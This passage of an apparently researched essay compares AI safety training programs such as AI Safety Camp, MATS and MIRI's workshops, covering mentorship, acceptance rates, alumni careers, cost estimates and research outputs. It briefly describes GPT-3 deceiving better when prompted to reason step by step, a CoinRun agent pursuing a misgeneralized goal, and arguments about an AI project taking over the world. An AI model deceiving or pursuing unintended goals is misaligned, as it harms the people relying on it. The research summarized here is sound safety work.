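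His weights therefore partly support his doubt that better topics at AISC6 would make up for any loss of engagement. Better topics would mostly improve the research, which he considered only 15 percent of the camp's value. They might also help with signalling, since good results impress employers more when the question is sensible.

### The "hero licence"

Gavin Leech attended the camp and co-founded Arb Research, which later surveyed the camps' participants. He said the main thing he got from the camp was probably a "hero licence", meaning social encouragement and less uncertainty, which let someone attempt ambitious work without waiting for permission. He guessed that perhaps a quarter of his cohort needed this, but suspected that the benefit mattered less for such people because so much research depends on independence and conviction.

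Leech imagined that this kind of encouragement worked twenty times better in person. Steiner's interviewees tended to think they would prefer a remote camp, though they hadn't tried both. The two views are compatible if online work is more convenient but does less to change what people believe they can do.

Leech added that rejection probably does the most harm to uncertain applicants who feel they need permission. He recalled acceptance rates of 80 percent for the 2018 camp and about 3 percent for MATS in 2023. Linsefors's figures for AISC1 support the first rate, but the second was too low, at least for summer 2023, when MATS accepted 69 of 461 applicants, or 15 percent. The camp could still encourage many people whom MATS would have turned away.

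MATS selects scholars by mentor, but once they were in, it gave some of them similar encouragement to ask their own questions. One summer 2023 scholar had assumed that researchers had already answered or dismissed every question one could ask about a paper. By the end, the scholar was more confident about proposing hypotheses and believed there was still plenty of easy, useful work to do.

### Mentors' questions at AISC6

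Ellen reported early feedback from AISC6 while the camp was still running. About three mentors were slightly negative about mentoring a team, and three others were somewhat to very positive. The camp had 13 teams, so he probably hadn't heard from all the mentors. He called the teams' progress mixed.

Some mentors may have been disappointed that so many teams departed from their plans, but Ellen didn't connect this with the negative feedback. He expected about two participants to keep working with their mentors individually, a benefit that a rating of the team wouldn't reflect.

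A mentor's question could also attract someone the camp would otherwise have missed. A 61-year-old writer with a doctorate in symbolic AI joined AISC6 to design a tabletop role-playing game about alignment, based on an idea by Daniel Kokotajlo. The writer had come mainly to learn and meet people, and was extremely happy with the result. By the end, the writer felt less knowledgeable about alignment than at the start, and took this as a sign that they had learned a lot.

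Few people have compared the camp directly with MATS. In a comment under *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, a participant from spring 2022 wrote that MATS "could not have replaced AISC" for them, but called this anecdotal. Another participant left a job, spent four months learning and working on a camp project, and then attended MATS. They also became active in EleutherAI, an open research group, because the camp mentors spent a lot of time there. For this participant, the two programs were successive stages rather than alternatives.

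### How MATS scholars and mentors rated each other

There is little testimony from the 2021 trial. Hubinger told Chris Leong that SERI's help let him mentor more people than he could have alone, but that doesn't explain what his trainees got out of the arrangement. MATS published much more about its summer 2023 cohort of 60 scholars and 15 mentors.

On average, scholars rated their mentors 8.0 out of 10 and their likelihood of recommending the program 8.9. Scholars differed widely on how much of the program's value came from their mentor. One put it at over 90 percent, mostly from discussing research and discovering small misconceptions. Another put it at 70 percent and expected to have worked on "far less promising stuff" without the mentor's judgment. A third put it at 20 percent and described a mentor who mostly listened, reviewed the team's paper and made some introductions.

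The percentages shouldn't be taken too literally. Rocket and colleagues print almost the same comment beside 65 percent and 40 percent, so either two teammates agreed on the facts but chose different numbers, or someone made a copying error. Scholars often rated their mentor highly but gave them less of the credit because they had also gained a lot from other scholars and from researchers in Berkeley. In the next cohort, 38 percent called mentorship the most valuable part of the program, according to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*.

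Steiner's finding and MATS's ratings conflict less than they appear to. He made an exception for mentors who gave a lot of time, and SERI had told applicants to expect one to two hours of mentor time a week. Even so, 55 percent of the scholars who answered thought their mentor probably or definitely wouldn't give them more time if they asked. Selection may also explain some of the difference, since MATS scholars had applied to work with particular people, while camp participants before AISC6 had not.

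MATS mentors were also more positive than AISC6 mentors. They rated their support for scholars' research continuing at an average of 8.1 out of 10, with 46 percent of projects receiving a 9 or 10. They rated scholars' ability to steer their own research at 7.1, where 7 meant the scholar could usually find and pursue fruitful directions independently. Not every mentor answered, and each applied their own standards. The mentors had chosen these scholars from a large pool, so some scholars could probably have worked independently from the start.

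MATS asked scholars what they would have done that summer otherwise. Half said they might have done research independently, and 46 percent that they might have studied on their own. Of the 17 scholars who compared that alternative with MATS in an optional survey, nine thought they would have spent the time somewhat less usefully and eight much less usefully. But fewer than a third of the cohort answered, and they were comparing MATS with their likely alternative, which for many meant working with far less support. Nobody asked how they would have done with the same money, office and colleagues but a research question of their own, and scholars could only have guessed, since they hadn't attended such a program.

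### Following a mentor's agenda and leaving it

Jay Bailey, a software engineer, joined the winter 2022–23 cohort and later described it in *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*. He wanted to get into MATS, so he applied to a wide range of mentors who might take him, and Owain Evans and Beth Barnes both accepted him. Barnes worked on evaluations, or tests of what AI systems can do, and Bailey doubted that governments or companies would act on the results. He chose Evans, though he wasn't very excited about that work either. He later thought he should have talked to both of them first.

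Evans had a list of projects for teams to do under his supervision, but the projects weren't ready when the scholars arrived. While waiting, Bailey and another scholar tested whether GPT-3 became better at deception when they prompted it to reason step by step. It did, and they wrote up the result within a day or two. Evans asked them not to publish it because he worried it might help people make AI systems more capable. Bailey disagreed about the danger but accepted the decision. He wrote that it had the side effect of "curbing my agency", and that he became reluctant to push ideas independently.

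Bailey partly blamed himself. He said he should have been more resilient, had spent too much time on mathematics that didn't suit him, and had come to see Evans's close involvement as a good thing. His account still shows how a mentor can discourage a trainee's own questions without forbidding them. The first of his own questions that Bailey pursued led to a result that worked, but he couldn't show it to anyone outside.

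He was free to leave the agenda afterward, and he moved to mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside trained neural networks. He decided that it didn't suit him and eventually took a job on the British government's AI task force, doing the evaluations work he had turned down. Rocket and colleagues report that scholars occasionally switched streams during the program to find a better match, and that some mentors encouraged scholars to change projects often to develop their judgment.

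A scholar who left could still lose the mentor's endorsement for the extension, which accepted 25 of 33 applicants in 2023. The camp's organizers had once considered assessing participants to recommend them to senior researchers, but decided against it, partly because people might feel watched and start competing with each other.

John Wentworth's stream worked very differently from Evans's. In *How (not) to choose a research project*, Garrett, Chu and Johannes describe spending their first weeks in summer 2022 looking for a question. They first wanted a general method for turning intuitive concepts, such as roundness or agency, into exact mathematical ones. Wentworth called it the best proposal he had heard yet, but they dropped it after reading a book on probability theory and talking to Alexander Turner. They then planned to improve on information theory, until Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder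 of MIRI, asked for a concrete example of how that would help and they didn't have a good one.

Their third idea was to study how a language model's weights change when developers train it further with rewards. They also objected to the teams Wentworth had drawn from a hat, and he readily agreed to rearrange them. They warned readers not to trust a mentor's praise, explaining in a coded footnote that their proposal was among the first he saw and that the others were even worse.

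These three had about as much freedom as an early camp team, but far better access to people who could find flaws in their ideas. They abandoned two bad projects within weeks, while a camp team waiting for an adviser to answer an email might have spent its whole program on the first one.

Wentworth also tried to teach scholars to form their own views. Rohan's *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth* describes six weeks of exercises from the online training he took with Wentworth in late 2022. On the first day, participants paired off to find something about alignment they disagreed on, then changed partners and had to find a new disagreement. Rohan noticed that he mostly didn't have views of his own yet. In the last week, participants used a set of questions about the field's most important problems to make a research plan, then presented it to Wentworth.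 Rohan found this useful but couldn't make a very good plan, because he was unsure how to divide his time between learning and research. Wentworth replied that many of the exercises had needed more time.

These accounts come from five scholars, four of them in one stream, while MATS counted 58 scholars in the winter cohort alone. They show that a scholar's freedom depended heavily on the mentor, but they are too few to show how common each experience was. A contractor for MATS interviewed seven current and former mentors about the 2022 cohorts, and they disagreed about how trainees acquire good judgment. One said there was no good substitute for talking to a mentor who already understood the problem well. Others thought people often had to spend a long time working on the problem themselves.

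## Counting careers: hires, new researchers and cost

Funders wanted to know whether these programs produced researchers, and they couldn't learn this from favorable testimony. MIRI reported how many people it had hired from its events, and MATS surveyed its alumni about their current work. AI Safety Camp's organizers paid an outside firm to estimate how many people had entered the field because of the camp.

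### Hires from MIRI's 2015 events

MIRI published two counts of the people it recruited through its 2015 events, and it isn't clear that they match. In its review of 2015, MIRI credited the six summer workshops and the first MSFP together with two job offers, to Mihály Bárász and Scott Garrabrant. In its account of the summer 2016 program, MIRI credited the 2015 MSFP alone with one full-time and two part-time researchers.

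The most likely explanation is that the review counted full-time offers, while the later account counted people who had started work, including part-timers. MIRI (2015) described both offers as full-time jobs. Garrabrant started that December, but Bárász still hadn't joined when the review came out in 2016. The full-time researcher from MSFP was therefore probably Garrabrant, in which case he attended both the program and at least one workshop. MIRI didn't name the part-timers, but they may have been research associates, whom it began paying in 2015. On this reading, MIRI gained three researchers from the events, and a fourth planned to join later.

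Four recruits from 40 workshop visitors and at least 14 people at MSFP is a good result for an employer. But MIRI hired four full-time research fellows in 2015 and credited only one of them, Garrabrant, to the events. It also attributed the two job offers partly to its summer fundraiser, which raised more than $600,000.

A hire is fairly strong evidence of ability, since MIRI had seen these people work before hiring them. It is weaker evidence that the events changed anyone's career, because someone who travels to Berkeley for a workshop on logical uncertainty may already be looking for such a job. MIRI's count also leaves out attendees who went on to do alignment research elsewhere.

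### Arb Research's assessment of AI Safety Camp

The camp had no jobs to offer, so its organizers needed another measure. They commissioned Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which appeared in January 2024. The main evaluator, Sam Holton, had no connection with the camp, but Arb's two directors, Gavin Leech and Holton's co-author Misha Yagudin, had both attended it. The directors and the camp's organizers could comment before publication.

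Holton tried to estimate how much difference the camp made compared with what participants would have done without it. He focused on how many people became AI safety researchers because of the camp. He reasoned that a short program probably couldn't make people work harder or better for years afterward, but it could bring them into the field.

His team looked up the publications of 101 people from AISC4, AISC5 and AISC6. They found 21 who had published nothing before the camp and at least one work on AI or AI safety afterward, excluding the camp project and anything that continued it. Holton then removed those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people, or 7.9 percent of the 101, who had plausibly changed course.

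The team also surveyed participants from every camp and received 24 replies, a response rate of about 10 percent. Four said the camp was pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. Elsewhere the assessment puts the number who called the camp pivotal at five, including Leech. Holton considered 4 out of 24, or 17 percent, too high because he thought people with strong opinions were more likely to reply. For a lower bound, he assumed the camp was pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply, which gives 4 out of 249, or 1.6 percent. He estimated 5 to 10 percent for future camps, with 70 percent confidence.

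The floor is probably too low. If the eight people Holton identified really did change course because of the camp, they alone make up 3.2 percent of the 249. The 7.9 percent figure is also uncertain. Even if he classified everyone correctly, a true rate anywhere from about 4 to 15 percent could easily have produced eight cases among 101 people.

The larger uncertainty is what the eight would have done without the camp. They had already heard of AI safety and chosen to apply, so some might have published anyway. The count could also be too low, because the rule against counting follow-on work could exclude people the camp helped most. Holton considered Lucius Bushnaq the most impactful of the respondents who called the camp pivotal. Bushnaq wrote on AI Safety Camp's fundraising page that he continued his AISC6 project for two years, first on grants and then at Apollo Research, a company that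 tests AI systems for dangerous behavior.

The organizers counted 91 participants across these three camps, ten fewer than Holton tracked. He probably started from a list of accepted applicants, since his figure of 32 for AISC4 matches the number accepted, while only 24 took part. Using 91 would raise the rate slightly, to 8.8 percent.

Holton chose AISC4 to AISC6 because they were all online and long enough ago for participants to have published since. But participants proposed the projects at AISC4 and AISC5, while mentors proposed them at AISC6, so the pooled rate can't show whether either arrangement produced more researchers. Separating the eight people by camp wouldn't help much, because one or two people's careers would decide the comparison. AISC6 had about as many participants as the other two camps combined, so if the format made no difference, about four of the eight should come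 from each format.

### The cost of a new researcher

Holton used the conversion rate to estimate what a funder pays for each additional researcher:

cost per new researcher = annual cost ÷ (conversion rate × number of participants)

He assumed 100 participants a year and used the organizers' proposed budgets, which ranged from $60,000 to $300,000. The table includes the two rates he used and the survey's lower bound of 1.6 percent.

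| Conversion rate | New researchers per year | Cost of each at $60,000 a year | Cost of each at $300,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 5% | 5 | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 1.6% | 1.6 | $37,500 | $187,500 |

The highest figure is about 31 times the lowest. Arb Research's headline range of $12,000 to $30,000 comes from the middle two of its four cases, which pair the small budget with the low rate and the large budget with the high rate. This pairing would make sense if the larger budget, most of which would pay for stipends, doubled the share of participants who became researchers, but the assessment gives no evidence that it would.

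Holton calculated that the Long-Term Future Fund paid people an average of $53,000 a year to build their skills in AI safety. Even on the generous assumption that every grant produced a new researcher, he concluded that the camp compared favorably. To match that cost on the small budget, the camp would have to turn only 1.1 percent of its participants into researchers, which is below the survey's lowest estimate. On the large budget it would need 5.7 percent, near the bottom of Holton's range. The case for a cheap camp is therefore much more secure than the case for one that pays stipends.

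The calculation takes a rate from AISC4 through AISC6 and applies it to the budgets of later camps, where research leads proposed the projects. It also leaves out the unpaid time of participants and mentors. Holton acknowledged that extra researchers may not help much if the field is short of money to employ them.

Nobody has made a similar estimate for MATS, but its grants allow a rough comparison. The two main grants for the summer 2022 cohort come to about $43,000 for each of its 31 scholars, compared with $600 to $3,000 for each camp participant under Holton's assumptions. Even if every MATS scholar became a researcher only because of the program, the cost per new researcher would be above the top of Arb's headline range.

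Holton's measure doesn't count the value of making existing researchers better or faster, so it doesn't show that MATS is a bad use of money. MATS's leaders said they aimed more to improve existing researchers than to bring new people into the field. In response to the assessment, Kidd argued that MATS should be compared with junior researchers who get a grant, move to a research hub and hope a mentor answers their emails. He said many of the applicants MATS rejected were already very proficient researchers or engineers.

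### Where MATS alumni went

MATS's figures describe where its alumni ended up more than how the program changed their plans. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* draws on 72 survey replies, from 46 percent of alumni up to summer 2023. Asked about their current work, 49 percent of respondents chose "working/interning on AI alignment/control" and another 29 percent were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78 percent. If no nonrespondents were doing such work, the share of all alumni would be 36 percent. The true figure is probably well above that, since some alumni may have been too busy with alignment research to reply.

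Of the respondents to the MATS survey, 68 percent had published alignment research during or after the program, most commonly as a LessWrong post. MATS says that for 78 percent, presumably of those who had published, the publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. This figure is hard to interpret because it combines the two answers, and someone who says "possibly" may mean only that they can't rule it out. Ten percent thought MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 8 percent thought it had made the quality much higher.

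More MATS alumni gave substantial credit to their fellow scholars (82 percent) than to mentorship (72 percent). Some of the program's results may therefore have come from putting scholars in the same office, which could also be done in a program where scholars choose their own questions.

The survey also included a question about harm. Most respondents who described any mentioned minor harms, such as having less time to improve their programming. One respondent found the experience slightly negative overall. They left feeling that they had no place in the AI safety community, and became less involved.

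The answers combine the 2021 and 2022 cohorts with the summer 2023 cohort. The earlier cohorts made up about 95 of the roughly 155 alumni, but MATS didn't report how many of the 72 replies came from them. The newest survey, MATS (2026), is even less help. It received 123 replies in the third quarter of 2025, with no stated response rate. Its table of outcomes covers 106 people from summer 2023 onward, so at most 17 respondents belonged only to earlier cohorts. Ten of the 60 people in the summer 2023 cohort replied, and nine of them reported working at an AI safety organization. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were much more likely to answer, and treats the results as an upper bound.

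In that survey, 32 people said MATS had helped by improving their research or technical skills, 30 by strengthening their résumé, 24 through professional connections and 21 through a mentor's reference. MATS concluded that alumni named skills less often than contacts and credentials. Skills were the most common single answer, so this is true only when contacts and credentials are added together.

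In its call for applications to the ninth program, MATS said that 80 percent of alumni from before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10 percent had co-founded start-ups in the area. In its announcement for summer 2026, MATS gave about the same percentages and a total of 446 past fellows. MATS did not say in either announcement how many alumni it had traced. The closest thing to an outcome report for the early cohorts alone is a comment that Kidd wrote before the summer 2023 program. He said, without giving totals, that alumni had published safety research, joined organizations such as Anthropic and MIRI, and helped found others, including Leap Labs and Apollo Research.

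### Comparing the programs

MATS's 78 percent and the camp's 7.9 percent measure different things. The first is the share of respondents doing alignment work, whatever they would have done otherwise, and the second is Holton's estimate of how many people changed course. The camp's most comparable figure comes from the Arb survey, where 17 of 24 respondents, or 71 percent, worked in AI safety or had side projects in it. Using that figure removes most of the apparent tenfold gap between the programs, though including side projects makes the standard looser and the camp's response rate was much lower.

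Holton's measure would also be unfair to MATS. Kidd described the ideal applicant as someone with technical research experience, preferably at a postgraduate level, and a strong wish for a career in alignment research. Holton's measure left out people with earlier research experience, so it would have excluded many of the people MATS most wanted, even if the program had helped them a great deal.

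The programs' acceptance rates also differed, though by less than the gap between the 80 percent and 3 percent that Leech remembered. Within MATS, individual mentors accepted between none and 31 percent of their applicants in summer 2023, according to MATS. The table uses the camp organizers' own tally, which doesn't give a separate number accepted for AISC6, so the table shows the number who took part.

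| Program | Applied | Accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISC1, 2018 | 31 | 27 | 87% |
| AISC5, 2021 | 39 | 23 | 59% |
| AISC6, early 2022 | 229 | 45 took part | 20% |
| SERI MATS, summer 2022 | – | – | 33% |
| MATS, summer 2023 | 461 | 69 | 15% |
| MATS, summer 2026 | about 2,200 | about 120 | 5% |

In 2022 the camp accepted a smaller share of its applicants than MATS did. It had become much more selective at AISC6, which could explain any greater career success there just as well as the mentors' questions could. The acceptance rates don't show which group was more able, since MATS's selection questions probably discouraged weaker candidates from applying.

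Some successes also appear in more than one program's count. AI Safety Camp lists two founders and four employees of Apollo Research among its alumni. MATS also lists Apollo among its alumni's start-ups, and one respondent to its 2024 survey wrote that Apollo "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". Both programs may have been necessary, in which case each can truthfully claim the company, but adding their counts would include it twice.

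A count of jobs can include outcomes that the people counting consider harmful. The camp's organizers list a position at OpenAI among their alumni's jobs, but say they consider such positions "net negative" and have serious concerns about jobs at other companies developing advanced AI.

### The 2024 dispute over the camp's funding

The Arb assessment came out as the camp was running short of money. In *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, the organizers wrote that they were running AISC9 without funding for 130 participants on 26 projects. They said they couldn't run another camp without funding, and cited Arb's headline cost range in their appeal for donations.

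One commenter thought there was a more than 30 percent chance that funders had a good reason for refusing. The commenter argued that the camp probably no longer attracted the strongest people because MATS had become more prestigious. Only two of the eight papers the organizers listed dated from 2022 or later, and neither had appeared at a top conference. The commenter also objected to counting researchers, saying that a few people produce most of the valuable research, and suggested adding up the value of what recent alumni went on to produce instead.

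Linsefors replied that the camp deliberately had a lower bar than MATS, to give a chance to people more selective programs would miss. She pointed out that some participants later got into MATS, which suggests that MATS hadn't yet recognized their ability or that the camp had improved it. She agreed that a few people matter a great deal, and said she had asked Arb to interview the most successful alumni about how much they owed to the camp. She said the list of papers covered only direct results of camp projects, and that many alumni had since published much more. An alumnus at Apollo who had given the camp €5,000 added that eight papers since 2018 was never a high rate, so having few recent ones didn't show much of a decline.

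Oliver Habryka's criticism was harder to answer with Arb's data. He had evaluated the camp, probably AISC8, for the Long-Term Future Fund, and almost none of the research leads or their directions excited him. He considered funding only the teams he liked, but there were too few, and he recommended against a grant. He still felt good about the fund's grants to earlier camps, but he thought the newer leads were much weaker and that the earlier camps' record was therefore a poor guide to what the next one would achieve.

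That is a reasonable objection to Arb's cost estimate. But Habryka was judging the proposals rather than what participants later did, and researchers in this field often disagree about which directions are promising. Linsefors later guessed that the new format had changed how Habryka evaluated the camp, because it drew more attention to the projects. Under the earlier format, participants chose their topics after being accepted, so funders had no list of questions to judge.

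Commenters also disagreed about how far to trust a report that the camp had paid for. One thought evaluators very rarely strongly criticize a client in public, even if they expect no further work. Linsefors said the payment was a one-off and that she and Ellen had wanted to test their own beliefs. Ellen agreed that readers should read the report with some skepticism and look for weak premises.

The camp survived, and AISC10 had 405 applications and 32 projects. According to AI Safety Camp, donors gave $65,500 for AISC10 through Manifund, a crowdfunding site, and private donors gave another $7,500. The camp also received $30,000 from individual grantors at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but not one of the fund's main grants. When the organizers asked for more money for AISC11, one donor, Austin Chen, gave a small amount but hesitated to give more. He was confused about why other donors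 weren't more enthusiastic, and said he was mostly relying on what he had read online.

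## Tracing research back to who chose the question

Papers and forum posts often show whose question a piece of research answered, how long the answer took and who used it afterward. Career counts leave this out, and one good result can matter more than many jobs. But people have to choose which results to look at, and they tend to pick the ones that worked.

### Garrabrant's conjecture

At MIRI's first introductory workshop of 2015, which was about decision theory, Scott Garrabrant made a conjecture about what would follow if a program did something it in fact doesn't do. If a statement A is false, mathematicians can sometimes prove both "if A, then B" and "if A, then not B". Garrabrant proposed that when one proof is much shorter than the other, the shorter proof shows what would really have followed from A. He deliberately left "much shorter" undefined. Most of the others thought he had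 to be wrong until they looked for a good counterexample and couldn't find one. They started calling it the "Trolljecture".

Sam Eisenstat, who worked at Twitter and had been at the same workshop, found a counterexample. In Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, an agent chooses between two actions. Action 2 always yields 5. Action 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, is consistent, and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 only if it can prove from those axioms that action 1 would yield 10.

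Mathematicians believe the axioms are consistent, so the natural answer is that action 1 would have yielded 10. But if the agent found its proof, it would take action 1, and the axioms would prove that it received 10 and therefore that they were consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, such axioms can prove their own consistency only if they are inconsistent. The same reasoning works in Peano arithmetic, which therefore proves that if the agent takes action 1, the axioms are inconsistent and the payoff is 0. Peano arithmetic has no proof that the payoff would be 10, so the conjecture gives the wrong answer.

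Eisenstat also explained what had gone wrong. The proof works backward from the action to the search that caused it, whereas a sensible "what if" follows only the action's effects. A different group of visitors returned to proof length at the last of the six workshops, in August 2015. Eisenstat refuted a revised conjecture as well, and MIRI eventually rejected the approach, though its researchers still gave it some thought. MIRI had chosen the topic, but one visitor asked the question and another answered it.

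### Logical induction

Garrabrant is better known for logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical claims. Most of its early history took place outside MIRI's events. Garrabrant's *History of the Development of Logical Induction* begins in June 2013 with his first post on LessWrong. That December he described a proposal to Abram Demski, whom he knew from a local LessWrong meetup. Demski turned out to be one of very few people working on the same problem. They started the first MIRIx group in April 2014 and had given up on the proposal by the time they visited MIRI in August.

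Garrabrant then set the group a test. The Ackermann function grows so fast that nobody can compute the first digits of its later values. If those digits follow Benford's law, a common pattern in such sequences, about 30 percent of the values begin with a 1. He wanted an algorithm that would learn to assign that probability without computing the values. He found one in March 2015, but it was so ugly that he asked MIRI for a summer job to turn it into a paper. MIRI hired him as a contractor.

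When Garrabrant attended his first workshop that May, he had been thinking about the problem for nearly two years and was already working for MIRI. MIRI later credited its 2015 events with leading to his full-time job offer, but those events had not introduced him to the subject or the organization.

The events did help. The May workshop set aside time for writing blog posts, which he made a major part of how he motivated himself. At the first MSFP that July, he defined a subgoal that he called his first noticeable step toward combining MIRI's two requirements for logical uncertainty: probabilities should respect known logical relationships, and they should match observed patterns.

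In February 2016, two months after he joined MIRI full-time, he realized while walking to work that both requirements were special cases of a rule about betting. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats each claim as a share that pays $1 if the claim is true, and its probability as the share's price. Suppose a reasoner prices "this program outputs 3" and "this program outputs 7" at 60 cents each. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.20 and will never owe more than $1. Or suppose the reasoner keeps setting a price of 5 cents on claims that a particular distant digit of π is a 7. A trader who buys all of these shares spends 50 cents on every ten and wins about $1.

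Under the rule, no trading strategy may earn unlimited profits if a computer can work it out reasonably quickly and it risks only a limited amount. Garrabrant and Jessica Taylor of MIRI worked out the core of the proof on the day Garrabrant had the idea, and he and his colleagues spent the next six months cleaning up the theory. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced the result that September. In *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)*, a MIRI representative recalled hoping for serious progress on any of five big problems within five years, and counted logical induction as such progress. Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", because it uses its resources inefficiently and its guarantees hold only in the long run.

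Garrabrant chose the question himself and took 32 months to get from his first post to the main idea. He spent much of that time in a small local group without a mentor, and made the final step as a paid researcher with expert colleagues nearby. His case supports letting people choose their own questions, but also giving them a salary, colleagues and a lot of time.

### The writing days of 2018 and 2019

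The 28 posts that Pace collected from 2018 and the 32 from 2019 were much smaller efforts, since attendees had only a day to write up ideas they already had. MIRI highlighted several of the 2019 posts, including ones by Evan Hubinger, John Wentworth and Daniel Kokotajlo.

Wentworth wrote at least three of the posts in *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019*, one of which built on logical induction. MIRI also highlighted his "Embedded Agency via Abstraction", which argued that the problems of an agent that is part of its own world are mostly problems of abstraction, or how to discard detail and keep what matters. Wentworth had chosen this question himself, and it became the center of his research agenda. Three years later, trainees applied to his SERI MATS stream to work on it, and one team there began its search for a project by looking for a way to turn intuitive concepts into exact ones.

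Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* is about agents that care only about the consequences of their actions. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if resisting would have worse consequences, so whoever commits first has an advantage. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. Each agent therefore wants to commit early, before it has thought carefully. Kokotajlo imagined two AI systems that each commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share. Because their definitions of fairness differ slightly, they are locked into a war when they meet years later.

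He presented the post as a clearer statement of a problem that people had discussed since at least 2016, a date he later corrected to 2009. He thanked Wentworth and three others for conversations. In September 2020 he added that he considered the problem one of the most important things to think about. People were still citing the post in 2026, including in a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems.

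Another of his 2019 posts held up less well. In it he argued that even if AI speeds up technological progress gradually, a project with a lead of a few months to three years might become able to take over the world. A few months later he found that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If everyone starts producing ideas ten times faster, a project that stays the same number of ideas ahead has only a tenth of its former lead in time. Commenters had criticized the right step, but as far as he could tell none had found the mistake. He still thought such a takeover was possible, but recommended leaving the post out of LessWrong's review of the year. MIRI had highlighted both posts soon after the writing day, so experienced readers couldn't easily tell which one would hold up.

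### Research from the camps

"Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments" came from a team that met at AISC1 in 2018: James Bell, Linda Linsefors, Caspar Oesterheld and Joar Skalse. They wanted to know what happens when a system learns by trial and error in an environment that responds to its policy (its general way of choosing) as well as its actions.

The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if it expects the player to take only that box, and leaves it empty if it expects the player also to take an open box containing $1,000. Suppose a learning agent takes only the closed box with probability *p*, and the predictor fills it with the same probability. The average payoffs are then:

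closed box only: $1,000,000 × *p*

both boxes: $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000

Whatever *p* is, the agent finds that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. It therefore learns to take both, the predictor stops filling the closed box, and the agent ends up with $1,000. If it had always taken only the closed box, it would have received $1 million each time.

The team proved a general version of this for agents that learn the value of each action. Such an agent can settle only on a policy whose actions are all the best available to an agent following that policy. At least one such policy always exists, but in some environments the agent normally can't settle on any policy.

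The team published a first version in December 2020, more than two and a half years after the camp, and presented the paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021. The team got its start at the camp, but those ten days on Gran Canaria can only have been a small part of the work.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" came from AISC5 and reached ICML, a leading conference, in July 2022, about eighteen months after the camp began. In 2019, Hubinger, Garrabrant, Skalse and two others had argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization* that a system trained toward one goal might learn a different one that gave the same results during training. Jack Koch, James Le and Jacob Pfau, working with Lauro Langosco, set out to find real examples of systems that keep their skills in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal.

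The researchers used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. This is more worrying than a system losing its skills, because a system without skills could do little with the wrong goal. Lee Sharkey joined from another AISC5 team that was also studying CoinRun agents. Robert Miles later explained the result in one of his popular videos about AI safety.

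The trainees chose this project themselves, but established researchers had raised the concern behind it, and Hubinger could easily have listed the same experiment among problems for his scholars. Participants who choose their own question may still advance someone else's research agenda.

"Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target: A Survey" came out of AISC6, where mentors proposed the projects. Marius Hobbhahn and Eric Landgrebe wrote it with their mentor, Beth Barnes. They surveyed about 1,000 people in the United States and found strong disagreement on moral questions such as abortion. Respondents were much more favorable to settling such disagreements through a process of reflection, such as a debate between well-intentioned experts. This matters for alignment because developers might find it easier to agree on a process for an AI system to follow than on a set of moral views.

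The survey appeared at a NeurIPS workshop in late 2022, within a year of the camp's start, so it took much less time than either of the other papers. A survey is quicker to finish than a theorem, and a workshop is easier to get into than the main conference. The camp project was called "Pipeline for Measuring Misalignment", which suggests the team had moved some way from Barnes's original question.

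### What SERI MATS scholars wrote

The distillations from the 2021 trial covered other researchers' ideas as well as Hubinger's. Ryan Kidd wrote about Paul Christiano's concept of inaccessible information, which is information an AI system has that people can't easily check. Callum McDougall wrote about Wentworth's hypothesis that different minds tend to arrive at the same abstractions. McDougall then joined the AISC6 team that asked why evolved and trained networks divide into modules, a question that came from Wentworth's work. So writing distillations could lead people into a mentor's agenda, as the organizers had hoped.

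In summer 2022 some scholars wrote about Hubinger's ideas again. "Training goals for large language models", one of several posts from July 18 that link to *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, takes its central term from him. By December two scholars, Johannes Treutlein and Rubi Hudson, had a more original result with Oesterheld, from the AISC1 team, about AI systems that make predictions. Hubinger hoped people could use these systems more safely than systems that act on their own, but a prediction can change the outcome it predicts.

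Forecasters often use scoring rules that reward honest probabilities. Treutlein, Hudson and Oesterheld showed that these rules can fail when the forecast affects the outcome. Suppose that announcing a probability *p* for some event makes its true probability 0.3 + 0.5*p*. A forecast of 60 percent is then accurate, since 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. But under the usual squared-error score, where lower is better, the expected penalty is 0.3 − 0.1*p*. The forecaster does best by announcing 100 percent, for a penalty of 0.20 instead of 0.24, even though the true probability is then only 80 percent. The inaccurate forecast scores better because it makes the event more certain. The three researchers developed this into a conference paper with Emery Cooper in 2023. The general problem came from the mentor's agenda, and the scholars found a precise question within it that they could answer.

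In the winter 2022–23 cohort, Jesse Clifton, who studied conflict between AI systems, mentored a scholar working on commitment races, an idea Kokotajlo had written about as an attendee at the 2019 writing day. The scholar proposed that commitments become binding only after a compulsory delay. Each party would then confirm or withdraw its commitment, and could make that decision depend on the others' decisions. The scholar acknowledged that this could start new races.

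A team of four in the same cohort moved away from its mentor's subject and took its question from other established research. It extended a method by Colin Burns and his colleagues, who looked inside a language model for a pattern that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation. Such a pattern might show what the model treats as true without people having to label any answers. The project had little to do with Wentworth's theory of abstraction, but Wentworth supported the team's application for further funding.

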